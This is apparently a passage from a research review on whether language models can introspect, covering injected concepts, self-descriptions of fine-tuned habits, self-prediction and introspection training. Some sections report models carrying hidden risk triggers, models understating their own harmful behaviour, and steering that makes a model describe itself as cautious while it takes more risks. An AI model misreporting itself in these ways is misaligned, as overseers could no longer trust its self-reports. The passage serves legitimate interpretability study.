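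The shared peak is weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Lindsey used the same kind of concept vector in both tasks, taken from the layer of the injection, so the peak may just mark where those vectors capture concepts best. The separate peak for prefills is stronger evidence for separate mechanisms, because the vectors were the same there too. But it doesn't rule out a general record, since the J-space band in Sonnet 4.5 covers both depths, and circuits at different depths could use the same record differently. Gurnee and colleagues found an example of this when they gave Claude passages that implied a concept, such as France, and asked it to name the concept or avoid naming it. Removing the concept from the early J-space layers barely affected Claude's ability to name it when asked, but made Claude about five times as likely to name it when asked not to. Removing it from the late layers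 made Claude less likely to name it under either instruction.

The evidence so far best fits a mix of the two. A shared store seems to hold content that the model can use both in what it says and in silent reasoning. Separate checks detect whether a name is familiar, whether a reply was prefilled and probably whether something unusual is present. These checks could pass their results to the store without being part of it.

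Damaging each component in one model and measuring every kind of self-report would test this.

| Damage | Prediction of a general record | Prediction of narrow checks |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the J-space content or the broadcast heads | Naming, detection, prefill judgements and admissions of ignorance all get worse | Naming gets worse, and the yes-or-no judgements mostly survive |
| Hold the injection gates at their resting values | Other self-reports get worse too | Only detection gets worse |
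| Force the familiarity signal on | Judgements about injections and prefills change too | Only claims to know a name change |

Gemma3-27B would be a good candidate because researchers have already mapped its gates and it has public transcoders. Adding a J-lens takes few prompts and little time. Nanda used only 25 prompts for Qwen 3.6 27B, and fitting one to a 397-billion-weight Qwen model with four prompts took about an hour.

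The experiment would also need to compare self-reports with answers about something other than the model's own state, such as the language of a passage. All of these answers are verbal, so removing the J-space might damage self-reports only because it damages the model's ability to put things into words. Swapping J-space content already changes what Claude says about a passage's language. If removing the J-space damaged self-reports no more than answers about the passage, the J-space would be a general pathway for verbal output rather than a record of the model's own state.

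## How do models come to describe habits they were never told about?

When fine-tuning changes how a model behaves, the model can sometimes describe the change, even though no training example described it. Describing a habit doesn't require noticing a passing internal state, but it remains to be explained how training on behaviour alone could also teach a model to describe that behaviour accurately.

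### Learned risks and random preferences

The risk experiment by Betley and colleagues comes from their 2025 paper *Tell Me About Yourself*. The models were trained on choices such as one between a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller guaranteed reward. The examples always favoured the same kind of option but never labelled it as risky, so the models had to come up with the word "risk-seeking" themselves. In the same paper, models that had learned to write code with security holes described their code as insecure. In a third experiment, a model learned to play a game in which it gets a person to say a target word, such as "ring", without using the word itself. It could later indicate what the target word was.

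A one-word trait is fairly easy to guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini preferences that they couldn't have guessed. The researchers invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and +100. The agent chose the option with the higher score:

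score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where x is an option's normalised value on an attribute and w the agent's weight for it. Suppose Macbeth's weight is −80 for ceiling height and +40 for natural light. If one condo is 0.5 higher than another on both attributes and equal on the rest, its score is lower by 20 and Macbeth rejects it.

The models trained on 50 choices per agent and never saw the weights. Plunkett and colleagues used the models' new choices to estimate the weights they had learned, then asked the models for the weights in separate conversations. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without this fine-tuning, the same models' reports correlated at 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. The reports were still far from perfect, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29%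 of the variation.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting, and note that fine-tuning might have taught them, as a side effect, to report the weights without introspecting. It is also unclear whether the preferences were the model's own. The model was prompted to imagine being Macbeth, so it may have learned a fact about a character called Macbeth, much as it had earlier learned facts about Shakespeare's Macbeth.

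### One vector with two effects

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what fine-tuning on the risk task changes inside a network. They trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) in a single layer of Gemma 3 12B, which worked as well as training them in every layer. They recorded what these weights contributed at 40 token positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about naval history. Nearly all the contributions lay along the same line in activation space, so the fine-tuning did little more than add one steering vector, whatever the text.

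The researchers then replaced the added weights with a single vector, which they trained directly while leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They added the vector at the last token before the model's answer. With it, the model described its attitude to risk at least as accurately as the fine-tuned version had. When the researchers applied the logit lens to a vector from a model trained on safe choices, the top words included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages, as well as the seemingly unrelated "clarinet".

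Wang and colleagues propose what they call a fuzzy hypothesis, in which the base model already represents the trait and circuits for many different tasks use that representation. Pretraining could well produce such a representation, because people who write about taking gambles also tend to describe themselves as daring. Fine-tuning rewards only the risky choices, and one way to produce them across many scenarios is to push a layer's activations towards "risk" in every context. The question "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" passes through that layer too, so its activations get the same push.

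Some invented numbers show the effect. Before training, the logit for the gamble is 1 below the logit for the safe option, so the model gambles 27% of the time. When asked about itself, it gives "risk" a logit 2 below "safety", so it answers "risk" 12% of the time. The added vector raises the gamble's logit by 3 relative to the safe option's, and the logit for "risk" by 4 relative to "safety". The gamble and "risk" are now each 2 above their alternatives, so the model chooses the gamble 88% of the time and answers "risk" equally often. Training rewarded only the change in its choices, and the model never examined those choices to work out what to say.

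The same process can teach a model about things other than itself. In another task, the model learned the distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities, and could then sometimes identify it as Tokyo. Adding a vector at the codename's tokens was also enough to produce this ability. A model that says "I am risk-seeking" may therefore have reached a conclusion about itself in the same way, from training data that implied it but didn't state it.

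### Is a common cause a form of self-reading?

On this common-cause hypothesis, the added vector causes both the behaviour and the model's description of it, just as low air pressure causes both a storm and a falling barometer reading. The barometer is a good guide to the storm even though it measures only the pressure, and the model might similarly be detecting the added vector.

Lindsey favours this second reading, and takes the steering-vector result to suggest that models know their propensities at least partly through an introspective mechanism similar to the one that detects injected thoughts. The two experiments are alike in that researchers add a vector to the network's activations, and the model says something true about the vector that the prompt doesn't reveal.

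This mostly resembles naming an injected concept, though, rather than detecting that one was injected. A vector that stands for risk will make the word "risk" more likely when the model chooses between "risk" and "safety". Some of the questions also reveal that the model was altered. One begins "We have fine-tuned you to behave in a particular way" and asks which way, so the model only has to name the behaviour. A closer parallel to detection would be to ask the model whether anyone had changed its behaviour at all, and to check that an unaltered model answers no.

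Whether the answer counts as introspection depends on which state it describes. If "risk-seeking" refers to the risk representation active while the model answers, the report meets the definition, because that state causes it internally. If it refers to how the model chooses between lotteries, the report does not meet the definition, because that process doesn't cause it. Another useful test would be to ask a steered model about other people. If it called a stranger risk-seeking just as readily, the vector would be pushing the word "risk" into any suitable answer, with no special connection to the model.

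### How small a change is enough

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that would produce these self-descriptions. A LoRA adapter changes a layer's output from Wx to

h = (W + (α/r)·BA)x

where x is the layer's input, W its frozen weights, B and A the small trained matrices, α a scaling constant and r the rank, which limits how many independent directions the adapter can add. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A a single row a, so the added part is α·b·(a·x). It always lies along b, and the text can affect only its size and sign. In the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 model that they used for the risk task, such an adapter in one layer has about 18,000 trained numbers.

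The table gives the share of answers that correctly described the trained behaviour. The last two columns are for two target words in the persuasion game.

| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 100% | 76% | 64% | 53% |
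| One vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

A single added direction can't contain a new circuit that monitors the model's choices and summarises them, so whatever turns the change into words must already exist in the network. It might be the ordinary process of choosing a likely word or something more like introspection. These results don't distinguish the two.

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly perpendicular. Removing one vector's direction from the other hardly changed the results, and using a vector from the wrong task produced the right description only 10% to 22% of the time. They conclude that this kind of self-awareness is specific to each domain. The vectors are domain-specific, but a general mechanism for self-report could still detect both. The angles are also weak evidence for separate mechanisms,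 because Wang and colleagues found that training on the same function with different random seeds could produce vectors with little similarity.

### Where one vector falls short

Plunkett and colleagues' result doesn't fit the simplest form of the common-cause hypothesis. A constant vector could make a model prefer high ceilings in general, but it couldn't encode 500 separate weights and supply the right five for each agent. The network would need something that depends on the name in the prompt, as with the codenamed cities.

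Hidden triggers are also harder to explain. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to choose riskily when the prompt contained a trigger and safely otherwise. It learned to do this almost perfectly, but it did worse than the original model on questions about whether it had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues had reported better results. The common-cause hypothesis could plausibly explain Gemma's failure. A push towards risk also makes the word "risk" more likely, but learning to respond to a trigger needn't make any words about triggers more likely.

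Even for unconditional habits, the vector isn't always enough to make a model describe the habit. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) injected the trace that fine-tuning had left in a model's activations and counted how many of 12 prompts led the model to name the trained behaviour. For a behaviour involving German cities, the number rose by three, and the model began to mention "the German Reich". For the other two behaviours, the number fell by seven and by one.

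Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four models with 7 to 8 billion weights each, and measured what the models said about risk on two psychological questionnaires and what they did in two gambling games, one played by turning over cards and the other by pumping up a balloon. They compared each steering vector's effect with the effects of random vectors.

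| Source of the vector | Changed behaviour | Changed self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

The instruction vectors seem to change both behaviour and self-report, but much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, such as "flip as many cards as possible". When the researchers removed these and other surface features, only 32% of that effect remained. They also combined a vector that changes behaviour with the reverse of one that changes self-report. In 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, behaviour and self-report then moved in opposite directions, so a model might describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

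If the base model had a single representation of risk that controlled both choices and self-descriptions, these vectors should have captured it. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on risky choices may strengthen a connection that is weak in the base model. That explanation doesn't fit the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a trained vector changed Gemma's self-description without any change to its weights.

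The difference may come from how varied the training choices were. Kocielnik and colleagues took their behaviour vectors from choices in a single game, and the vectors kept only 7% of their effect in the other game. Those vectors may have represented turning over more cards rather than taking risks. Wang and colleagues' vector had to work across many scenarios, which would favour a more general idea of risk. Applying Wang and colleagues' vector in both games and both questionnaires would test this explanation.

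### Predicting its own answers

A model might also know its habits well enough to predict what it would do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave models a hypothetical prompt and asked about a property of the answer they would give. For example, a model might have to name the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

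Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new types of prompt. They also trained a second model on the same facts about the first.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Predicts itself | Another model predicts it |
|---|---|---|
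| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

The advantage held in both directions, so it can't simply reflect which model is more capable. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off after about 10,000 examples. But GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

Binder and colleagues propose that the models simulate themselves. The network computes "Fuji" as it would if it had to continue the sentence, and later layers extract the "u". This would explain why the models failed when the answer depended on a long reply, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since the network can't compute a whole story before producing one token. The proposal also fits the finding that the models had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in to a user's pressure. Singh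 and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access but point out that it doesn't require the model to represent its own state as such.

### Answers that carry over to questions about them

The first-word experiment in *Me, Myself, and π* suggests where the first step of such a simulation could come from. Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answer to a question with an arbitrary word. When they then gave the model the same question and asked it to predict the first word of its answer, the question still made that word more likely. The same happened when they trained the model to use a particular second word and asked about that. The model needed no training in self-prediction and no circuit for examining itself.

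In Binder and colleagues' task, the same kind of carry-over would supply "Fuji", and ordinary spelling ability would supply the second letter. Fine-tuning would then mainly teach the model to combine the two. Self-prediction could arise this way without dedicated circuitry, because anything that changes how a model answers a prompt could also change how it answers questions about that prompt. A good control would be to ask an unrelated question that also calls for one word, such as what a neighbour might say. If the assigned word appeared just as often, the model would only be repeating a trained response.

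*Me, Myself, and π* also reports a case that seems to go beyond one-word answers. GPT-5.2 predicted how it would judge ethical dilemmas after step-by-step reasoning, and its predictions were closer to its eventual judgements than its immediate answers were. In a smaller Qwen model, the prediction prompt spread attention more widely over the dilemma, which accounted for about 24% of the change in the answer in the case examined. Asking for a prediction may therefore just lead a model to consider the dilemma more carefully, which would improve its forecast even if it knew nothing about its own habits.

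### Do models just predict similar models well?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection to self-prediction experiments. If a model's answers fit the behaviour of similar models better than that of dissimilar ones, they will fit its own behaviour best, even without privileged access, because no other model is as similar to it. GPT-4o might be worse at predicting Llama simply because the two models differ.

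To separate the two explanations, Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including copies of OLMo that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct measure was

Δ(direct) = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

and the other came from asking the model which sentence was better English. If a model had privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match its own direct preferences better than those of a near-identical copy. They did not. Similarity between models predicted how well one model's answers matched another's preferences, and there was no extra benefit when the two were the same model. A second experiment on predicting words, which included nonsense sentences and random strings of words, had the same result.

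The models in this study weren't trained to predict themselves, so it doesn't directly contradict Binder and colleagues' work. In their later paper arguing for the privileged-access definition, Song and colleagues cite that work as evidence of such access in larger, fine-tuned models.

The similarity test may also be too strict to rule out self-simulation. A model that predicts its answer by computing it will also predict the answers of a near-identical copy, because the copy would compute almost the same thing. The test shows whose behaviour the predictions fit, but not how the model produced them. The correlation between stated and direct grammatical preferences is stronger evidence against self-simulation in untrained models, because it never exceeded 0.25, even within the same model. It should have been much higher if the model had used its own probabilities to state its preferences.

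Another experiment by Binder and colleagues partly answers the objection by comparing a model with its own earlier version. They took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to hypothetical questions. On prompts where this changed the model's behaviour, its predictions changed too, matching its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7%. But the same result would occur if training on answers carried over to questions about those answers, so the experiment is better evidence against mere similarity than for a special ability to introspect.

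Lindsey accepts that a model predicts its own behaviour better than other models do, and attributes this to the model's access to its own learned abstractions. On this view, the experiments show self-modelling but not awareness of the model's own processing. This seems the most reasonable reading, because a model contains the mechanisms that produce its answers and can use them to predict those answers without representing the mechanisms themselves.

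### Knowledge of AI models in general

Newer studies disagree about how far the advantage extends. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than explanations from models in other families did, even when those models were stronger. This held for Gemma 3 models, which have no hidden written reasoning to draw on. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign of privileged access.

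Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested habits that nobody had trained into the models for the experiment, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Across nine evaluations, they asked each model to predict its behaviour under different conditions and compared the predictions with what it did. Predictions based on a general description of the situation had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the model's behaviour.

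When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. But it was 0.28 when the same questions were about "capable AI agents in general", and averaging the other models' answers about themselves gave 0.35. The models differed a good deal in some of the evaluations, so each had something specific to itself to know. The only consistent effect of asking about "you" was that models understated their harmful behaviour.

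These results are compatible with the fine-tuning experiments. Training on hundreds of risky choices pushes a model strongly in one direction, and the resulting trait has a common name. A natural tendency to give in to users on some subjects but not others may come from many small influences and have no single direction in the network and no common name. If so, the common-cause hypothesis predicts that models will describe the first kind of habit well and the second kind poorly.

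Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour covered by the records, but the gains didn't carry over broadly to other behaviours. The training also changed how the models behaved, so they were partly describing their behaviour from before the training.

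## Does training for introspection create the ability or uncover it?

Blandfort and Pawar trained models to describe their own habits. Other researchers have trained models to report their internal states, and how much the network has to change is evidence about whether ordinary training had already built this ability. If a tiny change makes a network much better at detecting injected thoughts, the change is too small to contain a detector, so ordinary training must already have built most of one. If the network needs a large change, the new training may have built the detector.

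### A single trained vector

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* made the smallest such change. It trained one vector of about five thousand numbers and added it to the MLP output of a single layer in Gemma3-27B, keeping the model's 27 billion weights frozen. The training examples used 400 concepts, with ten injected and ten untouched trials for each. The target answer was that the model detected a thought about the injected word, or that it detected nothing if the trial was untouched.

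On 100 concepts left out of the training, the best vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and caused no false positives. The share of trials in which Gemma both detected and named the concept rose by 54.7 points. When Gemma's response was prefilled with a statement that it had detected a concept, correct naming rose by only 21.9 points.

The vector is the same on every trial, so any information about whether a thought was injected must come from the frozen network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" is −10 without an injection and −3 with one. The model then reports about 5% of injections and makes almost no false reports. If the vector adds 5 to both values, they become −5 and +2. The model now reports 88% of injections and makes false reports on less than 1% of trials without an injection, although the gap between the two values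 is still 7.

The trained vector seems to work at least partly by lowering the threshold for answering "yes". It contains a general "yes" direction, and it reduces the activity of the main gate behind Gemma's default "no". The layers where injections are easiest to detect stay roughly the same. However, some late features that had little influence before become important, so the vector may do more than shift a threshold. Adding a constant vector can switch on neurons that are normally inactive, which could in principle make the network compute something new.

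Removing Gemma's refusal behaviour is cleaner evidence, because it doesn't use any examples of injected thoughts. Erasing one direction in the model's activations that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at injection strength 2, and false positives from zero to 7.3%. Gemma had evidently been denying many injections that it could detect.

### Better answers without any training

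A prompt can have a similar effect without changing any weights. In the experiment from *Latent Introspection*, the researchers stopped steering Qwen-32B before asking the question. When the prompt only described the experiment, an injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%. After they added a document that explained how information travels through the key-value cache and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, an injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

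The researchers steered layers 21 to 42 of 64, but the logit lens showed the stronger signal inside the network appearing at about layer 48. The probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Gemma's gates also support "no" in the later layers, but nobody has tested whether Qwen has the same kind of components.

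Results from other prompts suggest that Qwen didn't need accurate information about itself. The researchers combined four descriptions of the experiment with six choices of background text, and scored each combination by averaging its accuracy on injected and untouched trials. With the document as background, the accurate description scored 69.6%, while a false one, which said that the researchers had fine-tuned the weights, scored 84%. A vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient also scored 84%, with meaningless filler text as background. In Llama-3.3-70B, adding the document to the accurate description lowered the score from 75.2% to 37.9%.

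A trained habit of denial would explain much of this pattern, since some prompts may not trigger the habit and others may outweigh it. The researchers suggest this, but they also consider that the habit might come from pretraining, or that the question is so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default. They haven't tested these explanations against each other.

Some of the improvement may not come from detecting an injection. A concept that steering has left in the cache may really be salient, so a model can answer the vague question correctly without noticing anything unusual. Injections also shifted Qwen's answers by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, but hardly at all on questions with obvious answers.

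### Training a detector

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) made much larger changes, fine-tuning seven models with LoRA adapters in the attention and MLP layers. They trained the models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others, injecting each concept's vector only at the last token of the prompt. Qwen 2.5 32B went from detecting 7.9% of injections to 95.5%, and it correctly named 71.2% of the concepts. Gemma 2 9B went from zero to 90.8%, while Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%. None of the trained models reported an injection when nothing had been injected.

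Adapters of this size contain many millions of numbers, so they could hold a new detector. To see what the adapters do, Rivera and Africa tracked the disturbance in Gemma 2 9B, which is the difference between the model's activations with and without an injection. They averaged the last-layer disturbances over the training concepts and called the result the detection direction. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the disturbances from new concepts, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity rose steadily from about 0.2 at the injected layer to about 0.75 at the last one, so vectors for different concepts turn towards a shared direction as they pass through the network.

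A fairly simple formula predicts the result of this turning:

Δ(last layer) ≈ A · v + b

where v is the injected vector, and A and b are a matrix and a vector that Rivera and Africa fitted on 140 concepts. For new concepts, the predicted disturbance had a similarity of 0.85 to the real one. When they added the prediction directly at the last layer, the probability of a reported injection was 0.503, compared with 0.502 after an ordinary injection. Adding the original concept vector there gave only 0.326.

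A formula of the same kind works almost as well for Gemma before training, but the disturbance it predicts doesn't trigger a report in the trained model. Rivera and Africa conclude that fine-tuning redirected an existing computation towards a report rather than building a new pathway. Even networks with random weights carry traces of an injection forward, though, so the existing computation may be quite basic and might owe more to the architecture than to anything Gemma learned.

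The trained detector is also narrow. Rivera and Africa made vectors by other methods and gave them the same length as the training vectors. The model detected 64% to 96% of those with a similarity of about 0.7 or more to the training vectors, but at most 9% of those below 0.3. This is partly by design, because training taught the model to reject random vectors. Many of the models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested without such training did report random noise, so fine-tuning may create a different detector from the one ordinary training produces.

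*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* gives the clearest example of a model that starts with almost no ability. Llama-3.2-1B had to identify which of ten sentences contained an injection. Before training, its average accuracy across layers and injection strengths was 9.6%, slightly below chance, and its best setting reached only 15.4%. After about 2,000 training examples, the average was 60.6% and the best setting reached 100%. Training with random noise instead of concept vectors gave an average of 14.9%, and injecting at the same layer throughout training gave 28.2%.

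In the larger models, the training mostly extended an ability they already had. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 16.8% to 28.3%, but it had reached 100% at its best setting before any training. The 1B model showed no usable ability at any tested setting beforehand, but even there, the training probably only had to connect an existing signal to an answer. OLMo's base model could locate altered sentences without any such training, although it couldn't reliably say whether a thought had been injected. But OLMo is much larger, with 32 billion weights.

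### What else improves

If training uncovered a general capacity for self-report, other kinds of self-report should improve too. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman tested this in Gemma3-27B in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*. They trained one adapter to say whether a concept had been injected and a second to also name it. They used a low injection strength and steered only the prompt. The untrained model detected fewer injections when it could answer only yes or no, as the playwright objection predicts, so they also asked about detection separately from naming.

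| Gemma3-27B | Reports an injection | False positives | Names the right concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, told to answer briefly | 37.2% | 75.4% | 0% |
| Trained to detect | 100% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Trained to detect and name | 100% | 0% | 84.6% |

Perfect detection hardly helped the model name the concept. This is unsurprising because the circuit in Gemma handles detection and naming mostly at different stages. The test of deliberate control is better evidence about a general capacity. Thompson and colleagues repeated Lindsey's experiment, in which the model is asked to think about a word while copying a sentence. Neither adapter produced a statistically significant change in how well the model's activations matched the instruction.

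They also asked the models to describe an injected concept without naming it. When asked whether the concept was living or nonliving, all three versions answered "living" for nearly every concept, including concrete and spears. These tests are weak evidence because each used only six concepts.

The lack of transfer is evidence against a hidden general capacity, but it doesn't show that training created the detector, because training could have uncovered one that was narrow from the start. Thompson and colleagues argue that the model's fast learning, in less than one pass through the data, supports the view that the untrained model already has some of the ability.

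Adding the single trained vector to Gemma made some other self-reports worse. The model recognised 16.1% of prefilled replies as not its own, down from 36.3%. When a hint had changed its answer, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 21.5% of the time on one benchmark, down from 37.5%, and 19.4% on another, down from 44.6%. Its replies in these tests were about half as long. The researchers suspect that the short, confident answers used in training taught Gemma a more assertive style, which may have hidden any wider benefit.

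Rivera and Africa found that models trained to detect steering were easier to steer towards wrong answers than the originals. In Gemma 2 9B, the success rate of such steering rose from 14.1% to 39.6%, partly because the original model often produced garbled text at high steering strengths while the trained one stayed fluent. The model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems also fell from 82.8% to 13.0%.

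*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* reports some transfer in the smallest Llama model. After being trained only to locate injections, the model was better at judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Its average accuracy rose only to about chance, from 30.2% to 52.2%, but its accuracy at the best setting rose from 49.9% to 100%, so the skill carried over for some layers and strengths. This is a fairly easy test of transfer because the two tasks are closely related.

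### Can training make ordinary activations reportable?

A model that detects injections may still be unable to report its ordinary activations. Tang and colleagues tested both abilities by training models to state, for example, how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. They compared the reports with the neuron's natural values and with values they substituted while the model was running. A model that reads the neuron should get both right. If it gets only the natural values right, it could be guessing from the text, and if it gets only the substituted values right, it is probably detecting something unusual.

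The causal bypassing that ordinary supervised fine-tuning produced was worst for neurons in late layers. Reports on them followed the natural values closely but were unrelated to the substituted ones unless the word was at the very end of the text. To prevent this, Tang and colleagues trained on both kinds of value with the combined loss

loss = w · L(natural) + (1 − w) · L(substituted) + β · KL

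where each L measures the error in the model's reports, w balances the two kinds of example, and the KL term penalises changes in the model's ordinary predictions. This made the reports depend much more on the neuron itself.

Another of their experiments tests more directly whether the original network already makes these values available. They switched the trained adapters off while the model read the text and on when it answered, so the adapters could use only what the original network had stored. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model reported natural values about as well as before, but its reports of substituted values fell to chance, even for early layers. When training included substituted values, keeping the adapters off during reading still usually made the reports worse. Training apparently had to change how the model read the text so that the neuron's value would be available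 later.

Training seems to have created the ability here, but this result may not apply to injected thoughts. The main model in the neuron experiments has only a billion weights, and one neuron usually produces a much weaker signal than a concept vector. The training also didn't produce a general ability to read activations. What the models learned carried over to new token positions, but they had to be trained separately on new neurons and layers. Partly different attention heads carried natural and substituted values, so a model that has learned to detect interventions hasn't necessarily learned to read its ordinary states.

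### Explanations that follow a changing model

Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that a model trained to explain itself generally explains itself better than another model can explain it. But training a model to describe its own behaviour can change that behaviour, so the training examples become out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked in *Introspective Coupling* whether the model then keeps describing its old behaviour or starts describing its new behaviour.

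They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer, such as "Hint: A", and recorded its answers with and without the hint. They then trained it to predict how its answer would change if the hint were absent. If the original model chose A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation was that the answer would change to B. The loss had two parts:

loss = −log π(explanation) + λ · KL(original answers, current answers)

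The first part rewards the explanation that fits the original model. The second part penalises changes in the model's answers, and λ controls how strongly. Even with this penalty, some answers changed during training.

On new questions where the trained model behaved differently from the original, it described its current behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements about people's stories, and 63% for refusals. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. When they trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the new explanations, it matched them only 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the model itself, so the changed behaviour wasn't simply easier to explain.

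Coupling depended on how they trained the model.

| Training condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Penalty on changes in behaviour | Explanations fit the current model better |
| No penalty | Explanations fit the original model better |
| At least 70% of the explanations fit current behaviour, the rest random | Coupling appears |
| 60% or fewer fit current behaviour | Explanations become inaccurate for both versions |
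| All explanations come from a Llama model | Coupling remains, with lower accuracy (69%) |
| LoRA adapters of rank 80 or below | No coupling |
| LoRA adapters of rank 96 or above | Coupling appears |

Guo and colleagues propose that the explanations must stay close enough to the model's current behaviour throughout training. But Llama's explanations agreed with Qwen's on only 53% of questions, below the 70% level at which random errors prevented coupling. The experiment with random errors used five times the usual learning rate because the errors did little damage at the usual rate, so 70% isn't a general threshold. Higher learning rates also widened the advantage for current behaviour, even as the model moved further from the explanations it was learning. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this result conflicts with their proposal.

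Coupling could arise because the model reuses the computation behind its answers when it explains them. To test this, Guo and colleagues copied activations between pairs of questions and measured how much each copy changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model with coupling, 0.53 in the one trained without the penalty, and 0.20 in the untrained model. Explanation training seems to have connected the explanations to a computation that already existed.

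Once that connection exists, the model can explain behaviour that it learned without explanations. Guo and colleagues also trained the model on invented questions with arbitrary answers, giving it only the answers. It then correctly explained how a hint would affect its answers to those questions 90.5% of the time, and 79.8% of the time for similar questions it had never seen. The explanation prompt contains the question, so the model could work out its answer without the hint and report it. This would be a form of self-simulation, which doesn't require the model to represent its own state.

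Ordinary post-training could create a similar connection by accident. Developers train assistants to behave in certain ways and also train them on statements about how assistants behave, some of which may have been written about other models. The experiment with Llama's explanations suggests that descriptions of other models can teach a model about itself if enough of them are also true of it. *Me, Myself, and π* found that a model can answer simple questions about its first word after training on the answers alone, so some self-prediction may not need descriptions.

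However, Qwen3-8B's ordinary training doesn't seem to have created much of this ability. Before the explanation training, the model gave the correct explanation only 14% to 18% of the time, even with examples in the prompt. The correct explanation in these experiments changes from question to question, so a model can't rely on a memorised statement. Ordinary descriptions of an assistant, such as the claim that it tries to be honest, are often general, and a model can learn to repeat them without connecting them to what it does.
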